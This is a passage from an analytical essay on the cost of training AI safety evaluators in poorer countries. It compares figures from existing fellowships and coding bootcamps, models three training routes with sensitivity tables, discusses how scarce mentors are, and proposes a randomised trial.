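Cost per practising evaluator = cost per entrant ÷ (share who finish × share who reach the standard × share who find evaluation work × share who stay in it)

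Suppose a course costs $100 per entrant and half of the entrants finish. Half of the finishers can still do the task without help a year later, a fifth of those find evaluation work, and 80% of those stay in it. Only 4% of entrants become practising evaluators, so the course costs $2,500 for each one.

Some of the entrants who became evaluators would have done so without the course, so a funder shouldn't credit the course with them. If that is true of 1% of all entrants, the course turned only 3% of entrants into evaluators, and each extra evaluator cost about $3,300.

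BlueDot's 2022 class shows how much the cost per person can rise after subtracting those who would have entered the field anyway. BlueDot Impact's *Case for support 2024-2026* gives a cost of £1,200 per student in 2023, which the organisation expected to fall to £550 in 2024. At the 2023 price, the 342 places in the 2022 class would have cost about £410,000, or £3,300 for each of the 123 people who were later working on AI safety. But BlueDot's staff thought that only about 20 of them had changed course because of the teaching, which raises the cost to about £20,500 each.

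Holton and Yagudin (2024), of the consultancy Arb Research, did a similar subtraction for AI Safety Camp, which puts beginners into research teams for a few weeks. Of 101 participants, 21 published their first work on AI after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Holton and Yagudin excluded 13 who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight. They concluded that 5% to 10% of participants become researchers because of the camp, at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each.

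That estimate depends heavily on Arb's judgement about the 13. Arb also surveyed former participants, and four of the 24 who replied called the camp pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of the roughly 225 who didn't reply, the share falls to 1.6%, and each new researcher would cost about $187,000 at the larger of the camp's proposed budgets. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors had attended the camp.

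### What reported programmes cost per extra person

TARA's first round cost 18,880 Australian dollars (A$), or about A$994 for each of its 19 finishers. *Zac Broeren's quick takes* (Broeren, 2026) reports that nine graduates had found a fellowship or AI safety role within a year, which puts the cost at about A$2,100 per placement. The finishers had estimated their chance of getting through the material alone at 41.8% on average. If the same share of the nine would have found their positions without TARA, the cost rises to about A$3,600 per additional placement.

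Volunteers also did much of the organising. If their time was worth A$40,000, which is a guess, each extra person cost about A$11,000. That is still cheap, but a fellowship is not a job, perhaps few of the nine are doing evaluation, and all of them lived in Australia.

Bootcamps in Latin America and the Caribbean offer a better comparison for poorer countries. Freund and colleagues report what several of them cost per student. Dividing that by the gain in technical work gives a rough price per extra person:

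| Bootcamp | Cost per student | Extra people per 100 | Cost per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti | $6,000 | 33 doing data analysis at work | About $18,000 |
| Argentina | $1,215, tuition only | 6.7 in jobs that involve coding | About $18,000 |
| Colombia | $815, tuition only | 6.7 in jobs that involve coding | About $12,000 |
| Peru, 400 hours | $1,300 | 1.5 in skilled formal jobs | Up to about $87,000 |

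These prices are not strictly comparable. The price for Haiti is based on one small class, without a lottery. The prices for Argentina and Colombia assume that the organisers paid for every place they offered, though 30% of the women offered a place never enrolled. If the organisers paid only for those who enrolled, the prices fall to about $13,000 and $9,000. The true prices may be lower still, since many women in the comparison group took other bootcamps.

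The cost for Peru is an upper limit, because 40% of the people offered a place didn't finish and may have cost less than the full $1,300 each. If they cost nothing, the figure drops to $52,000. The researchers also followed up at different times, from two months after the course in Argentina and Colombia to about a year after it in Haiti.

A bootcamp in Chile shows why it matters when jobs are counted. It cost about $1,420 per student, or roughly $18,000 for each extra formal job at six months. Outside the region around Santiago the gain didn't last, so no long-term cost per job can be calculated there.

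### A thousand evaluators by three routes

Suppose funders want 1,000 more people in poorer countries to spend at least a day a week on evaluation. They could offer an online course that people take alone. They could also invite those who finish it to join a weekly group in their own city, as TARA does. Or they could follow the group with a year's paid placement in a hospital, bank or regulator for everyone who reaches the standard.

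No programme has tried any of this for evaluation, so most of the inputs are guesses:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person who signs up online | $5 | $10 | $25 | Assumed |
| Finish the online course | 7% | 10% | 15% | Colombia (7%) and Costa Rica (10%); high value assumed |
| Online finishers who reach the standard with no more teaching | 3% | 10% | 20% | Assumed |
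| Online finishers who join a weekly group | 25% | 50% | 75% | Assumed |
| Cost per group place | $800 | $1,200 | $2,000 | TARA's budget, plus assumed pay for organisers |
| Finish the group course | 60% | 80% | 90% | Bootcamps (60%) and TARA (90%); middle value assumed |
| Group finishers who reach the standard | 40% | 60% | 80% | Assumed |
| Find evaluation work without a placement | 2% | 5% | 20% | Assumed |
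| Cost of a year's placement | $12,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 | Assumed |
| Do evaluation work after a placement | 30% | 50% | 70% | Assumed |
| Stay in the work | 70% | 80% | 90% | Assumed |
| Of those who find work without a placement, share who would have found it with no training | 20% | 50% | 80% | Assumed |

The price of a group place is based on Kyriacos's original grant proposal, *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, which budgeted $14,901 for 25 learners, or about $600 each, for teachers, computing, food and rooms. The middle value doubles this to pay the organisers. Kyriacos estimated that flying people in and housing them would have cost five to ten times as much. Residential courses also use more staff. ARENA (2026) had two managers and four teaching assistants in London for 27 people, while one of TARA's remote assistants guides about 26.

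The $20,000 for a placement could cover a salary of $800 a month, a third of a mentor's $24,000 annual salary, and $2,400 for computing and administration. An experienced evaluator from a rich country would cost several times more, which is the main reason for the high value. Existing fellowships are much more expensive. The Cape Town fellowship cost about $20,500 per person for a few months. MATS (2026) offers fellows on its technical tracks $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month of computing, so 12 weeks can cost more than $60,000 before housing, meals and travel. Anthropic is spending $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, including $85,000 each for salary and benefits, according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026).

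With the middle values, 5% of the people who reach the standard find evaluation work without a placement, and half of those would have found it anyway. The three routes would then need roughly the following:

| | Online only | Online, then groups | Online, groups, then placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who sign up | 5 million | 2.1 million | 110,000 |
| Group places | None | 104,000 | 5,500 |
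| People who reach the standard | 50,000 | 50,000 | 2,600 |
| Part-time group teachers, each working for a year | None | 2,000 | 105 |
| Placement mentors, each working for a year | None | None | 900 to 1,300 |
| Years of other staff time | 250 | 1,150 | 150 |
| Total cost | $50 million | $146 million | $60 million |

Each teacher leads two rounds a year of 26 learners each, as TARA planned, and each mentor supervises two or three trainees. For the second-to-last row, I assumed one full-time administrator for every 20,000 online learners, 100 group places or 30 placements.

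Changing one input at a time shows which matters most. For the first two routes it is the share who find evaluation work, because its low and high values are ten times apart and the total moves in proportion. The next table changes only that share:

| Find evaluation work without a placement | Online only | Online, then groups | Online, groups, then placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $125 million | $365 million | $58 million |
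| 5% | $50 million | $146 million | $60 million |
| 10% | $25 million | $73 million | $64 million |
| 20% | $12.5 million | $36 million | $72 million |

Paying for placements is the cheapest route if fewer than about 4% of trained people would find evaluation work by themselves. Above that share, the online course is cheapest. Peru's results suggest that the share could easily be below 4% for people looking for a new job. For people who can evaluate AI in their current job, such as a nurse whose clinic uses a chatbot, 20% seems possible, which would make the online course the clear choice.

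The placement route costs about the same whatever happens in the job market, because it pays for the first year of work. Its total depends most on the price of a placement, ranging from about $39 million at $12,000 each to $126 million at $45,000. It also depends on whether hosts keep people on, and is about $104 million if only 30% do evaluation work afterwards.

With these numbers, groups without placements are hard to justify on cost. They cost about $2,900 for each person who reaches the standard, compared with $1,000 for the online course alone. They would be cheaper only if fewer than about 3.4% of online finishers could reach the standard unaided, which may well be true for designing tests but is less likely for labelling answers.

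The cost estimate for the online route also leaves out learners' time. With the middle values, 500,000 people would finish, spending 30 hours each, or 15 million hours in total. At $2 an hour, about what the Nairobi labellers took home, their time adds another $30 million. About 47,500 people would reach the standard and find no evaluation work. Some would use what they had learned elsewhere, but a course that advertised careers in AI safety would have misled most of them.

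All of these totals are rough. By the online route, 1,000 evaluators would cost about $1 million if every input took its most favourable value and more than $4 billion if every input took its worst. The formula also holds the share who find work fixed, but that share would fall as more people trained for the same jobs.

### Where the mentors would come from

Placements would probably run out of mentors before money. At MATS's ratio of about 100 mentors to 120 fellows, 2,600 placements would take about 2,200 mentors for a year, instead of 900 to 1,300.

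Mentors are already scarce in richer countries, according to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders whom MATS interviewed in late 2025. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) adds that many fellowships leave places unfilled even though they reject nearly all their applicants.

AI tools may not replace experienced supervision soon. The people MATS interviewed said experienced engineers get more out of coding agents than beginners do, because they notice when the code is badly designed. A trainee evaluator with an AI assistant would still need someone to point out when a test measures the wrong thing.

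If funders could find 50 mentors who each took three trainees a year, those mentors would supervise 150 placements a year and need more than 17 years to supervise 2,600. If a fifth of the trainees who become practising evaluators started mentoring two years after their placement began, the number of mentors would grow slowly at first, but the 2,600 placements would take about nine years. The first few classes should therefore probably favour people who would make good teachers, even if they are not the strongest testers.

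This is also a reason to pay mentors properly. MATS relies on volunteer mentors, as the Cape Town fellowship seems to have done. That can work for a few months a year, but an evaluator in Nairobi who gives up half the week to trainees loses income from other work. Mentoring accounts for $8,000 of the $20,000 placement, and cutting it would be a false economy.

### A trial that could replace the guesses

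A fairly small trial could test the weekly groups. An online provider would find people in several cities who had finished its course and wanted a place in a group. Half of them, chosen by lot, would join a 14-week group straight away, and the rest would wait until the trial ended. Most programmes already have more applicants than places, so the lottery would take little away from anyone.

A year after the groups ended, everyone in the lottery, including dropouts, would do a practical task such as finding planted mistakes. The researchers would also ask what work each person had done in the past month, in which country, and how many hours they had spent on evaluation. Someone who didn't know each person's group should check these answers against published evaluations or with employers.

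If 5% of the waiting group were doing evaluation work by then, about 435 people per group would be enough to detect a rise to 10%, assuming the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference and 5% risk of a false alarm. If the researchers lost touch with a fifth of the participants, they would need to start with about 545 in each group. At $1,200 a place, plus $100 for each person who took the test, the trial would cost about $760,000, compared with $146 million for the full group route at the middle values.

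A trial needs many more people when few of them end up doing the work. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share who do would take about 2,300 people per group. For the online course alone, the expected difference in jobs is so small that a trial would need close to 100,000 people per group, so it makes more sense to measure skill instead.

A trial of placements would need the fewest people, because their effect should be larger. Researchers could hold a second lottery for paid placements among everyone who passed the practical task. If a placement raised the share doing evaluation a year after it ended from 5% to 20%, about 75 people per group would be enough to detect the difference, and the placements would cost about $1.5 million. Hosts and mentors might refuse strangers chosen by lot, so they could first interview candidates and list everyone they would accept, and the lottery could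 draw from that list.

Both lotteries would produce figures for several rows of the input table, including the row that matters most to the first two routes. The waiting groups would also show how many people become evaluators without the extra help.
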